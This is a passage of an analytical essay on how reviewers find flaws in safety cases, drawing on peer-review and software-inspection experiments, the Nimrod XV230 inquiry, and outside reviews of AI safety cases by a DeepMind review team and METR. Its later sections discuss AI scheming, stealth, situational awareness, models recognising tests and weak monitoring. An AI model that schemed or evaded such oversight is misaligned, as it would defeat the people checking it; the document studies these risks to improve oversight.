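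The same arithmetic helps to compare training reviewers with hiring more of them. In the second paper, an untrained *BMJ* reviewer found 24% of the major errors, and one given the self-taught package found 35%. Two untrained reviewers would together find 42% if their misses were independent, or about 36% if the errors varied in difficulty as much as in the middle column. So adding a second reviewer helps at least as much as the package did. But training can also help in later reviews, if its effect lasts.

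Many committees would drop an objection that only one member raises, which is a mistake when each reviewer finds few of the flaws. If three reviewers each independently find a third of the flaws, two or more of them will agree on only 26% of the flaws, so a panel that requires two votes finds fewer than one reviewer alone. But keeping every objection also lets in more false ones. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of the sound steps, the three together could object to 27%. It would be better to collect all the objections and investigate each one, regardless of how many people raised it.

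### Giving each reader a task

Software researchers have tried to help each reader find more errors and to reduce the overlap between what different readers find. Their experiments mostly use requirements specifications, which are written before a program and set out what it must do. Like a safety case, a specification can be ambiguous, contradict itself or leave out something essential.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, gave two specifications to 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, working in teams of three. They had already run the experiment with 48 graduate students. The researchers planted no faults, but had found 42 in one specification and 26 in the other. They compared three methods:

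- With the "ad hoc" method, everyone received a list of the general kinds of fault and searched as they liked.
- With the checklist, everyone also received the same detailed questions, taken from checklists used in industry. An example is "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- With "scenarios", each person followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one kind of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent types of data.

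The table shows the average share of known faults that the teams reported.

| Method | Professionals, water-level monitor | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water-level monitor | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

The checklist never beat the ad hoc method, and among the professionals it did significantly worse. Scenarios did best in every column. Each of the professionals' figures is the average of only two teams, so the consistency across columns is more convincing than any one number. One weakness in the design was that teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them, and the researchers could not rule out that these teams were more able.

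After reading alone, the members of each team met to combine their lists. In their meetings, the professionals found new faults equal to 5.0% of the total, but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found. The students gained 3.9% and lost 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that people were persuaded that a fault was not one, or could not reconstruct why they had thought it was. A safety panel could avoid some of this loss by keeping every member's original list.

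Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tested a related method on software developers at NASA. Each developer read a specification in the role of someone who would later have to use it. A "tester" designed tests for each requirement, a "designer" sketched the program, and a "user" wrote a manual. A reader who has to write a test soon notices if the specification doesn't give the correct result, which is easy to overlook when only reading.

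In June 1995, 14 developers each read a specification for a cash machine or a parking garage in their usual way. Two days later, each learned one of the roles and used it to read the other specification. The researchers had planted 29 errors in one specification and 27 in the other. They simulated teams of three by combining individual developers' lists of errors. The middle column below is calculated from the individual results, assuming that developers miss errors independently.

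| Method | Average individual | Three readers if misses were independent | Simulated teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 25% | 57% | 48% |
| Assigned roles | 32% | 69% | 62% |

With both methods, the teams found fewer errors than the formula predicts, as expected if some errors were harder for everyone to find. Better individual reading alone would have raised the teams' results by about 12 points, and they rose by 14. On this rough comparison, most of the benefit seems to have come from giving each reader a better way to read, and little from giving the three readers different roles.

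The evidence for assigned roles is weaker than it appears in the table. Everyone used the usual method first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, as Basili and colleagues acknowledge. On specifications from NASA's own work, simulated teams improved only from 79% to 85%. In a pilot study with 12 developers, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant at the usual level. In one later replication, reviewers with assigned roles did better than those with a checklist on one document and worse on another.

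### Why a checklist can fail and a question can work

The checklist in Porter and Votta's experiment contained questions that readers could answer with a quick yes, but it gave them no procedure for finding out whether that answer was true. Reminders seem to have the same weakness. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found that emails reminding journal reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are. It also found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

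Reviewers catch much more inadequate reporting when they have to give a verdict on each part of a report. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) describes a test on about 120 reports of randomised trials. Early-career researchers completed a short online training module, then used a tool with questions about specific parts of each report, such as the method of assigning patients to groups. They flagged 84% of the inadequately reported parts, whereas the journals' usual reviewers flagged 19%. They also wrongly flagged 37% of the adequate parts, compared with 20% for the usual reviewers.

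The newcomers' higher false-alarm rate is a drawback, but they were still more than twice as likely to flag an inadequate part as an adequate one. The usual reviewers flagged both at about the same rate, so their objections on these points were almost no help in telling the two apart. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, because the newcomers' tool listed which items to check. The newcomers had training as well as the tool, and nobody tested either alone. Noticing that a report leaves out a detail is also easier than seeing that its reasoning is wrong.

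The newcomers' results also depended on the item. On randomisation, they flagged 76% of the inadequate descriptions and only 15% of the adequate ones. On the trial's outcomes, they flagged 95% of the inadequate descriptions and 57% of the adequate ones, so they objected to most of what they read. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports their scores in the training module, which may explain the difference. They got 92% of the answers about randomisation completely right, but only 35% of those about outcomes. A defined question directs reviewers to the right place, but they also need to know what a good answer looks like.

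Sub-claim B of the miniature safety case is about the monitor. A reviewer impressed by 97 flags out of 100 might answer yes to the general question "Is the evidence strong enough?" The table adapts four of the questions that Basili and colleagues gave to readers in the tester's role.

| Question while designing a test | What a reviewer of sub-claim B might notice |
|---|---|
| Do you have all the information you need to design the test? | Nobody has said who acts on a flag, or how quickly. |
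| Would the test give the right value in the right units? | The evidence counts flags, but the claim is about code that reaches a product. |
| Could someone else interpret the requirement differently? | "Harmful" may or may not include code that leaks a password. |
| Does the requirement make sense, given what you know about the system? | Staff wrote the test code, and the agent may write harmful code of a different kind. |

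A reviewer who had to design the test could reach the first two answers without any special talent for suspicion. The last answer also takes some knowledge of AI systems.

Basili and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Porter and others, readers with scenarios were no worse than other readers at finding faults outside their assignment. This is some evidence against the worry that narrow tasks make readers ignore everything else. But Porter and Votta's scenarios addressed fewer than half of the known faults, and Porter and Votta could write them only because they knew what kinds of fault to expect. The tester's questions have a similar limit, since they start from a claim the developer has already made. They would not lead anyone to the leaked password, which no claim in the case covers. One reviewer would need a different task, such as a STRIDE analysis, to find it.

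## The Nimrod safety case and the use of assigned critics

The *BMJ*'s reviewers read the papers but missed most of the planted errors. In the Nimrod case, one of the best-documented failures of a safety case, the independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports behind it. A course on finding flaws doesn't help a reviewer who hasn't read the reports, so the value of training depends partly on how often reviews fail for reasons like this.

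### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning. As Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the pilots turned for the nearest airfield, but the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

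Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry for the defence secretary and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and a hot pipe set it alight. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel is reasonable. But anyone could have found the danger, which was that fuel could reach a pipe at about 400 degrees in a part of the aircraft with no automatic system for putting out fires.

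The Nimrod's safety case should have dealt with this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Three organisations worked on it:

- BAE Systems carried out the first two phases.
- A project team at the Ministry of Defence was supposed to check BAE's work, and then had to decide how serious the remaining risks were.
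- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the others the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team accepted the work during what *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) calls "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The team later rated H73 as "tolerable".

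Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, so the earlier flights hardly tested it, and the air force had been flying the aircraft much harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but nobody treated the incident as a reason to rethink the safety case.

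### Which failures training could have prevented

The left-hand column of this table comes from the executive summary. The right-hand column is an inference.

| What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|
| QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports. | A rule that nobody signs for a report they have not read |
| QinetiQ never clarified its role, and sent a poorly briefed person to the key meeting. | A written description of the reviewer's task |
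| The ministry put a fairly junior person in charge, with too little supervision. | A more senior reviewer, or one with a senior person's backing |
| BAE did not disclose how many hazards were open. | A compulsory list of open hazards on the first page |
| The ministry's team rated a catastrophic fire risk as tolerable. | Training, or more knowledge of the aircraft |
| People treated 30 years of flying as proof of safety. | Training in how to weigh evidence |

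Training might have helped with the last two, but the first four did not depend on skill. Anyone who read the reports could have noticed that 40% of the hazards were open, even without a security mindset, but they also needed to be willing to hold up the project.

The second condition was hard to meet. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Haddon-Cave describes a culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions. Financial auditors face similar pressure when their managers penalise them for false alarms.

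Haddon-Cave also cites evidence that skill was lacking across the field. The safety researcher Tim Kelly observed that organisations often have someone able to write a safety case but nobody able to challenge one. Haddon-Cave also quotes a former railway inspector, who told an earlier inquiry that safety audits followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. The inspector said the auditors may have lacked skill, or may have believed that their job was only to check compliance.

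After an accident, investigators know which hazard to look for. A better-trained reviewer in 2004 would have faced a long list of open hazards and might have worried about a different one. But they could have refused to approve a case with so many unfinished entries, which would have been enough to keep H73 under discussion.

The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), including an independent airworthiness authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in its safety case. Very few staff at the Nimrod's home base had known the case existed, although the aircraft had leaked fuel since the 1970s. Some of the changes also reached reviewers' training material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

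### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case itself is the problem. In her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always construct an argument that something is safe, even when it isn't. If their goal is to prove safety, they will focus on the evidence for it. Her remedy, associated with her 2011 paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is for reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case took this approach.

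The Nimrod inquiry blamed the accident on a badly made safety case, along with design flaws, budget cuts and poor leadership, and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented it. The slides also claim that the inquiry held the use of safety cases primarily responsible, which overstates its findings. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The accident is therefore a better argument for using hostile reviewers than for abolishing safety cases.

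In Leveson's example of her remedy at work, people who were not advocates for a new American missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, all the components worked as intended, and the danger came from how they interacted.

The miniature safety case could fail in the same way if staff read the monitor's flags only on Mondays and another program releases all new code on Fridays. Each part works as designed, but harmful code flagged on a Thursday still reaches a product the next day, before staff read the flag.

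The missile review is impressive because it changed a real decision. But the reviewers also used Leveson's own method of analysis, which starts with a diagram of what controls what, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the method and how much came from wanting to find faults. The slides also don't give the share of scenarios that were realistic.

In a mailing-list debate among safety engineers, titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) wrote that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the developer doesn't choose what to show the regulator. This is too optimistic. The students who worked through the STRIDE checklists followed a required process and still missed most of the threats, and the ministry's Nimrod team failed to follow its safety management plan.

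Several practitioners defended safety cases. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft didn't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor who knew many assessors reported no systematic bias among those who worked with safety cases. The contributor added that some companies presented the same evidence about the same equipment under both systems. These are informed observations, but someone who shares the assessors' assumptions would find it hard to see whether the assessors were biased.

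Other contributors came close to Leveson's remedy but kept the safety case. Matthew Squair (2014) said he would have more faith in safety cases if they always had to survive "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if the case were an argument that the system was unsafe. Another message in the discussion listed the claim that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review.

The academic defenders of safety cases concede a good deal. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the criticism that developers only ever write the case once the system is finished, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously and describe the evidence that safety cases work as poor. They add that the evidence is poor for most safety activities, because the benefits are so hard to measure. They think researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives, such as detailed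 rules for each industry.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes that developers attack their own case as they write it. After adding each layer of claims, they list the serious challenges to it. A challenge can rebut a claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut it by attacking the link between the claim and its support. In the miniature case, a recorded escape would rebut sub-claim A. The suspicion that the agent recognised the tests undercuts rather than rebuts it, because the agent might still be unable to escape. The developers then answer each challenge by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, giving reasons for confidence, setting conditions on how people use the system, or monitoring it.

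His example is an insulin pump. The safety case first lists three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The developers ask whether the list could be incomplete, find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, and add these as a fourth hazard.

Self-criticism relies on the developers, who know the system best, but it also leaves them to judge their own answers. In the same example, the developers consider whether somebody could modify the pump and dismiss the idea based on their own tests. Hawkins therefore keeps an independent review, in which outsiders could check such dismissals. He has not yet validated the method on a complete system.

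### How far two careful readers agreed

A willing critic may still miss a lot. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two of the paper's authors separately looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Neither was an expert on the systems. They then compared notes and agreed on which objections were right. The column for errors that both readers found is calculated from the other figures.

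| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| **All three** | **27** | **26** | **8** | **45** |

The two readers had only eight of the 45 errors in common, partly because they treated one repeated bad inference differently. It appeared 15 times in the first case. Reader B flagged it every time, while reader A flagged it four times and then ignored it. If it counts as one error, there were 31 errors, of which reader A found 24 and reader B found 12. They had five of these in common, so the overlap is still only 16%.

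This overlap gives a rough idea of how many errors neither reader found. Reader A caught five of reader B's 12 errors, or 42%. If A also caught 42% of all the errors, there were about 58 errors in total, and the two readers together found just over half. The true number would be higher if some errors were harder for both readers to spot. But part of the disagreement was about what counts as an error. In the first case, for example, each reader flagged two ambiguous passages, but not the same two.

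Both noticed an error in the airspace case. The argument was that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, which left out what happens when an aircraft passes from one region to another. In the vertical spacing case, four premises supported the claim that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reader A may have found a greater variety of errors because of a stronger background in logic. If so, a course might help reviewers, but a comparison of two people can't establish the cause. They turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers without that background. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies the doubts that arise about real cases. Nobody seems to have tested whether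 learning either the list or the taxonomy helps people find more errors.

The list of fallacies also leaves out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments don't contain any. The Nimrod inquiry, which reported three years later, gives a reason to include it.

### Appointing a critic

If reviewers are too ready to agree, an organisation can make disagreement somebody's job. Management researchers have compared three ways for a group to reach a decision:

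- In **devil's advocacy**, one person or subgroup attacks the proposed plan.
- In **dialectical inquiry**, a second subgroup develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate.
- In the **consensus** approach, people discuss the plan until everyone can accept it.

For the miniature safety case, a devil's advocate would look for holes in the claim that the agent is safe. In a dialectical inquiry, which is close to what Squair wanted, a second team would write a case that the agent will cause a breach, starting from the assumptions that it recognises tests and that nobody acts on the monitor's flags.

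In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three approaches in a laboratory experiment. Groups that used either form of structured conflict made better recommendations than consensus groups and were better at identifying the assumptions behind them. Groups that used dialectical inquiry were best at identifying assumptions, a skill that matters for the deeper part of the security mindset. But the consensus groups were happier and more eager to work together again.

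In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) looked at why conflict helps by comparing each group's work with that of its average member. The groups that used structured conflict did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. People in the consensus groups seem to have had useful knowledge that never affected the group's answer, as in Klein's premortem on the military software.

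Other studies mostly support this. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, summarises past research as favouring both techniques over expert advice. The comparison is relevant because a reviewer who receives a polished safety case is also getting an expert's advice. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, favoured only dialectical inquiry, which led to better long-term planning than devil's advocacy or consensus and which participants liked more.

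These experiments were about business strategy, where nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a plan. They are good evidence that organised disagreement improves a group's recommendations, but they don't show how many real dangers a critic would find in a safety case, or how many false alarms the critic would raise.

An appointed critic may also be less useful than a sincere one. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group with people who had been told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated more and better thinking in the rest of the group. Listeners may discount objections from someone playing a part, and a critic who expects this may not press hard.

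A critic's sincerity matters less in safety reviews than in committee discussions. A written objection such as "nobody has said who acts on a flag" is right or wrong whatever its author believes. But sincerity may matter a lot when somebody has to decide whether an objection justifies a month's delay. A panel could get some of the benefits of both sincere and assigned critics by first asking its members privately how likely they think the case is to be right, and then appointing the least confident member as critic. That person would have real doubts and official permission to voice them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

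### Is the role more important than the training?

The Nimrod case and the devil's advocacy experiments support the view that organisations should focus less on training reviewers than on assigning someone to object and protecting that person. The experiments improved decisions by changing what people had to do in the discussion, without a long course in critical thinking. A well-trained reviewer would not have overcome most of the failures in the Nimrod review either.

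But the Nimrod project did have an assigned critic, the independent adviser QinetiQ, whose approach Haddon-Cave called "fundamentally lax and compliant". Appointing a critic achieves little if the critic has no clear task and nobody checks their work. Even a good role has limits. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial had a clear task and no reason to fear the authors, but they still missed most of the errors.

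The two remedies work on different stages of the same process. An objection can affect a decision only if the reviewer reads the flawed passage, notices the flaw and reports it. Multiplying the shares for these three stages gives roughly the share of all flaws that are reported. In the table, the figures for noticing come from the second paper in the *BMJ* trial, and the others are invented.

| | Read | Noticed | Reported | Flaws that reach the decision-maker |
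|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 50% | 24% | 50% | 6% |
| Training only | 50% | 35% | 50% | 9% |
| A clear, protected role only | 100% | 24% | 90% | 22% |
| Both | 100% | 35% | 90% | 32% |

The role matters more in this example because the reviewer starts out skipping half the document and not reporting half of the flaws they notice. A better role would add nothing for someone who already reads everything and reports every flaw they notice, but training would raise their result from 24% to 35%. Training alone would not have helped QinetiQ, because it read none of the reports.

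A company can find out which kind of reviewer it has before it pays for a course. It could ask reviewers to log which parts of the safety case and its evidence they have read, and have someone outside the project compare the reviewers' private notes with the objections in the final report. If whole appendices are unread, or serious doubts in the notes are missing from the report, the company should first address the reviewers' time, instructions and job security.

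## Outside reviews of AI safety cases in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 an outside team compared its members' first notes on a Google DeepMind safety case with their later analysis, and found four significant doubts in the notes that they had not developed. Their review is one of the first published outside reviews of an AI safety case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several more on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company similarly argues that its models pose little danger. Neither group tested a training course, but their reviews show what reviewers of AI safety cases notice and what they need to know to notice it.

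### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published its safety case in 2025. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. In simplified form, the argument has four steps:

1. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging the company.
2. An AI with bad goals, under similar oversight, would therefore need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is working.
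3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities.
4. It therefore lacks at least one of them, so it cannot cause severe harm.

Because the AI would need both abilities, the argument can still hold if one set of tests is misleading. Suppose each set has an 80% chance of being right that an ability is missing (the numbers here are invented). If the two sets are independent, there is a 96% chance that the model lacks at least one ability. But the argument fails if step 2 is wrong and an AI could cause severe harm without having both abilities. If there is a 30% chance of that, the argument supports its conclusion with only about 67% confidence (0.7 × 0.96), and even perfect tests could not raise that above 70%. A reviewer who asked which assumption the rest of the argument depends on, as in Yudkowsky's "deep security", would concentrate on step 2.

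### How the team worked

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. Between them they knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models. Some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

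The team first studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0, a method for examining them. Each member then read the DeepMind case alone and wrote down any doubts before the structured analysis began. In that analysis, the team examined the scope and logic of the case, drew a model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's work.

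Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify using the system. In these, the team criticized DeepMind's reliance on its tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company itself manages safety. The team had set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

The model of the system has 11 components, including the AI's memory, the tools it can use, the programs that monitor it and the person who approves its work. DeepMind's tests had examined only one of them, the language model itself. A reviewer who has to draw every part of a system, as with the diagrams in STRIDE, will see which parts the evidence doesn't cover.

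The team credits its method with revealing important concerns. However, Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, helped create Assurance 2.0, and no second team reviewed the same safety case using a different method or no method.

### Two accidents as counter-examples

The best-known objection in the review is to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The team looked for cases in which they had, and gave two examples:

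- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The team cites an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

In each case, someone made one change to a system with wide reach, and the usual controls failed to stop it. Nobody involved needed exceptional stealth, and an AI with similar access might not need it either.

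One counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and CrowdStrike's failure is a better one than Knight Capital's. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion but not Knight Capital's loss of $460 million. Google's controls may be better than those of the two companies, but to defend the safety case on that basis, DeepMind would have to describe the controls and give evidence that they work. The reviewers found that the safety case supported this part of the argument with little more than an intuitive comparison between AI systems and employees.

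They also couldn't tell where the AI would be working. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean only Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The possible harm, and so the strength of evidence a reviewer should demand, depends heavily on which one it means.

To weigh the test results, two members asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a model without an ability would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because the tests are too narrow or the model is holding back. A reviewer who began at 50% should then be only 61% sure that the ability is missing. (These percentages are invented, and the team published none because it considered such estimates too subjective.)

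Its verdict was that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities it would need in real use. The two members found that the exercise forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. This is somewhat like the result for British analysts trained in ACH, who judged individual pieces of evidence better but did not reach better answers.

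The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. Failing to define severe harm is a serious omission by that standard, but it would matter less in an exploratory research paper. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers and for making its tests public. DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

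### What the reviewers noticed on first reading

An appendix to the review contains the nearest thing to evidence on training. The team looked back at its members' notes from the first reading and found that, taken together, they already included many of the problems it later analysed in detail. The members could also tell at that stage that the case was incomplete. If DeepMind had been available for a continuing exchange, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing any more work.

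This suggests that the six weeks of structured review that followed did more to explain and support the verdict than to change it. The work was still worthwhile, because a developer can dismiss "the case seems incomplete" much more easily than a list of undefined terms and a counter-example with a date.

The team also reports that members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more on first reading, and calls the correlation clear. It gives no figure, and with only six people a correlation has to exceed about .8 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show which kind of experience helped. People who have tested AI models may notice different problems from people who have assessed railway signals, and a course might teach one kind of knowledge more quickly than the other.

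At the end of the project, the reviewers found four significant early doubts that the structured phase had not developed:

- The case asks whether the model could scheme, but not how likely it would be to try.
- It treats scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part.
- An AI would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
- The case calls itself an argument about inability, yet it relies on human oversight, which belongs to an argument about control.

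These points are not trivial. The third is another reason to doubt step 2, on which the whole argument depends. The software teams that Porter and Votta studied also lost track of some faults that individual readers had found. The DeepMind reviewers recovered their lost points because they had kept the original notes and checked them. They say they might have developed these points with more time, so the loss may not be due to the method.

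The review's members had studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, so their early success doesn't show that untrained readers can see most of what is wrong with a safety case. It could be due to that week of study, to their years of earlier experience, or to flaws that anyone would have noticed. To separate these explanations, the team would have needed similar people to read the case without studying the method first.

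The review also had no answer key, unlike the *BMJ* trial. The team counted a doubt as significant if they still thought it was at the end, and people who have spent weeks on an argument may come to agree that it is wrong for reasons unrelated to whether it is. Nobody knows how many real flaws all six missed, or how many of their objections a better-informed reader would reject.

The review recommends training for teams that know about AI but are new to safety cases. Members would read background material, attend a workshop with an expert, and practise on a small safety case that another team had already reviewed, comparing their findings with that team's. Trainees would at least learn what they had missed that the other team had found. The paper reports no test of whether such a workshop makes people better reviewers.

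### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

METR had much more contact with the developer. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. It used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own, for goals its developer did not intend, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and one by METR.

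For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted version of the report and questioned Anthropic in writing and in calls. It rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented its evidence adequately, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, reserving "critical" for those likely to affect the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was very low.

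Several objections concerned evidence that did not bear on the claim it was meant to support. For example, Anthropic had treated the fact that its model was easy to trick with malicious instructions as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely evidence at all. A model that is easy to trick may still be able to carry out complex plans.

In another example, Anthropic pointed to experiments in which researchers trained a model to behave badly and auditors found the bad behaviour. METR objected that the behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that the auditors' success was weak evidence that they would catch something subtler. Planted-flaw tests have the same limit, since reviewers who find a planted flaw may still miss a subtler one.

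METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, because such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

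Asking for the details behind an answer takes no rare talent, but METR had to know that this assumption mattered, and it needed someone inside the company who was willing to check. QinetiQ could have asked such questions about the Nimrod but didn't. METR also tried to verify the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

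An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues by revising its report or supplying more information. This is evidence that the review improved the report, but the lower count doesn't measure safety. Some of the remaining issues were new, and a company can also remove an objection by rewording a claim.

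In March 2026, METR reviewed another sabotage report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6, and again saw an unredacted version (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main worry was that the model may have recognised some tests as tests, which is the defeater from the miniature safety case.

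The reviewers also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had not caught, and inferred that there might be more. The small overlap between the two readers' findings in the study by Greenwell and colleagues supports the same kind of inference.

### A survey of 16 employees

In May 2026, METR published its review of a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and because AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields.

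The model had scored too high on most of the relevant tests for them to set an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in how Anthropic used the answers.

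The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as 16 who thought it was 0.1%, so the result can't distinguish a serious risk from a tiny one.

Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and others had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in conversation. Following up only the worrying answers is also a problem, because if the question was confusing enough for several people to misread it in one direction, some of the other 11 may have misread it in the other, and their mistakes would not be found.

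Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR discovered that the company had counted one of the five as a no, though that person had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The error was small and didn't change METR's conclusion, but a reader of the public report could not have found it, because METR learned of it through correspondence with the company.

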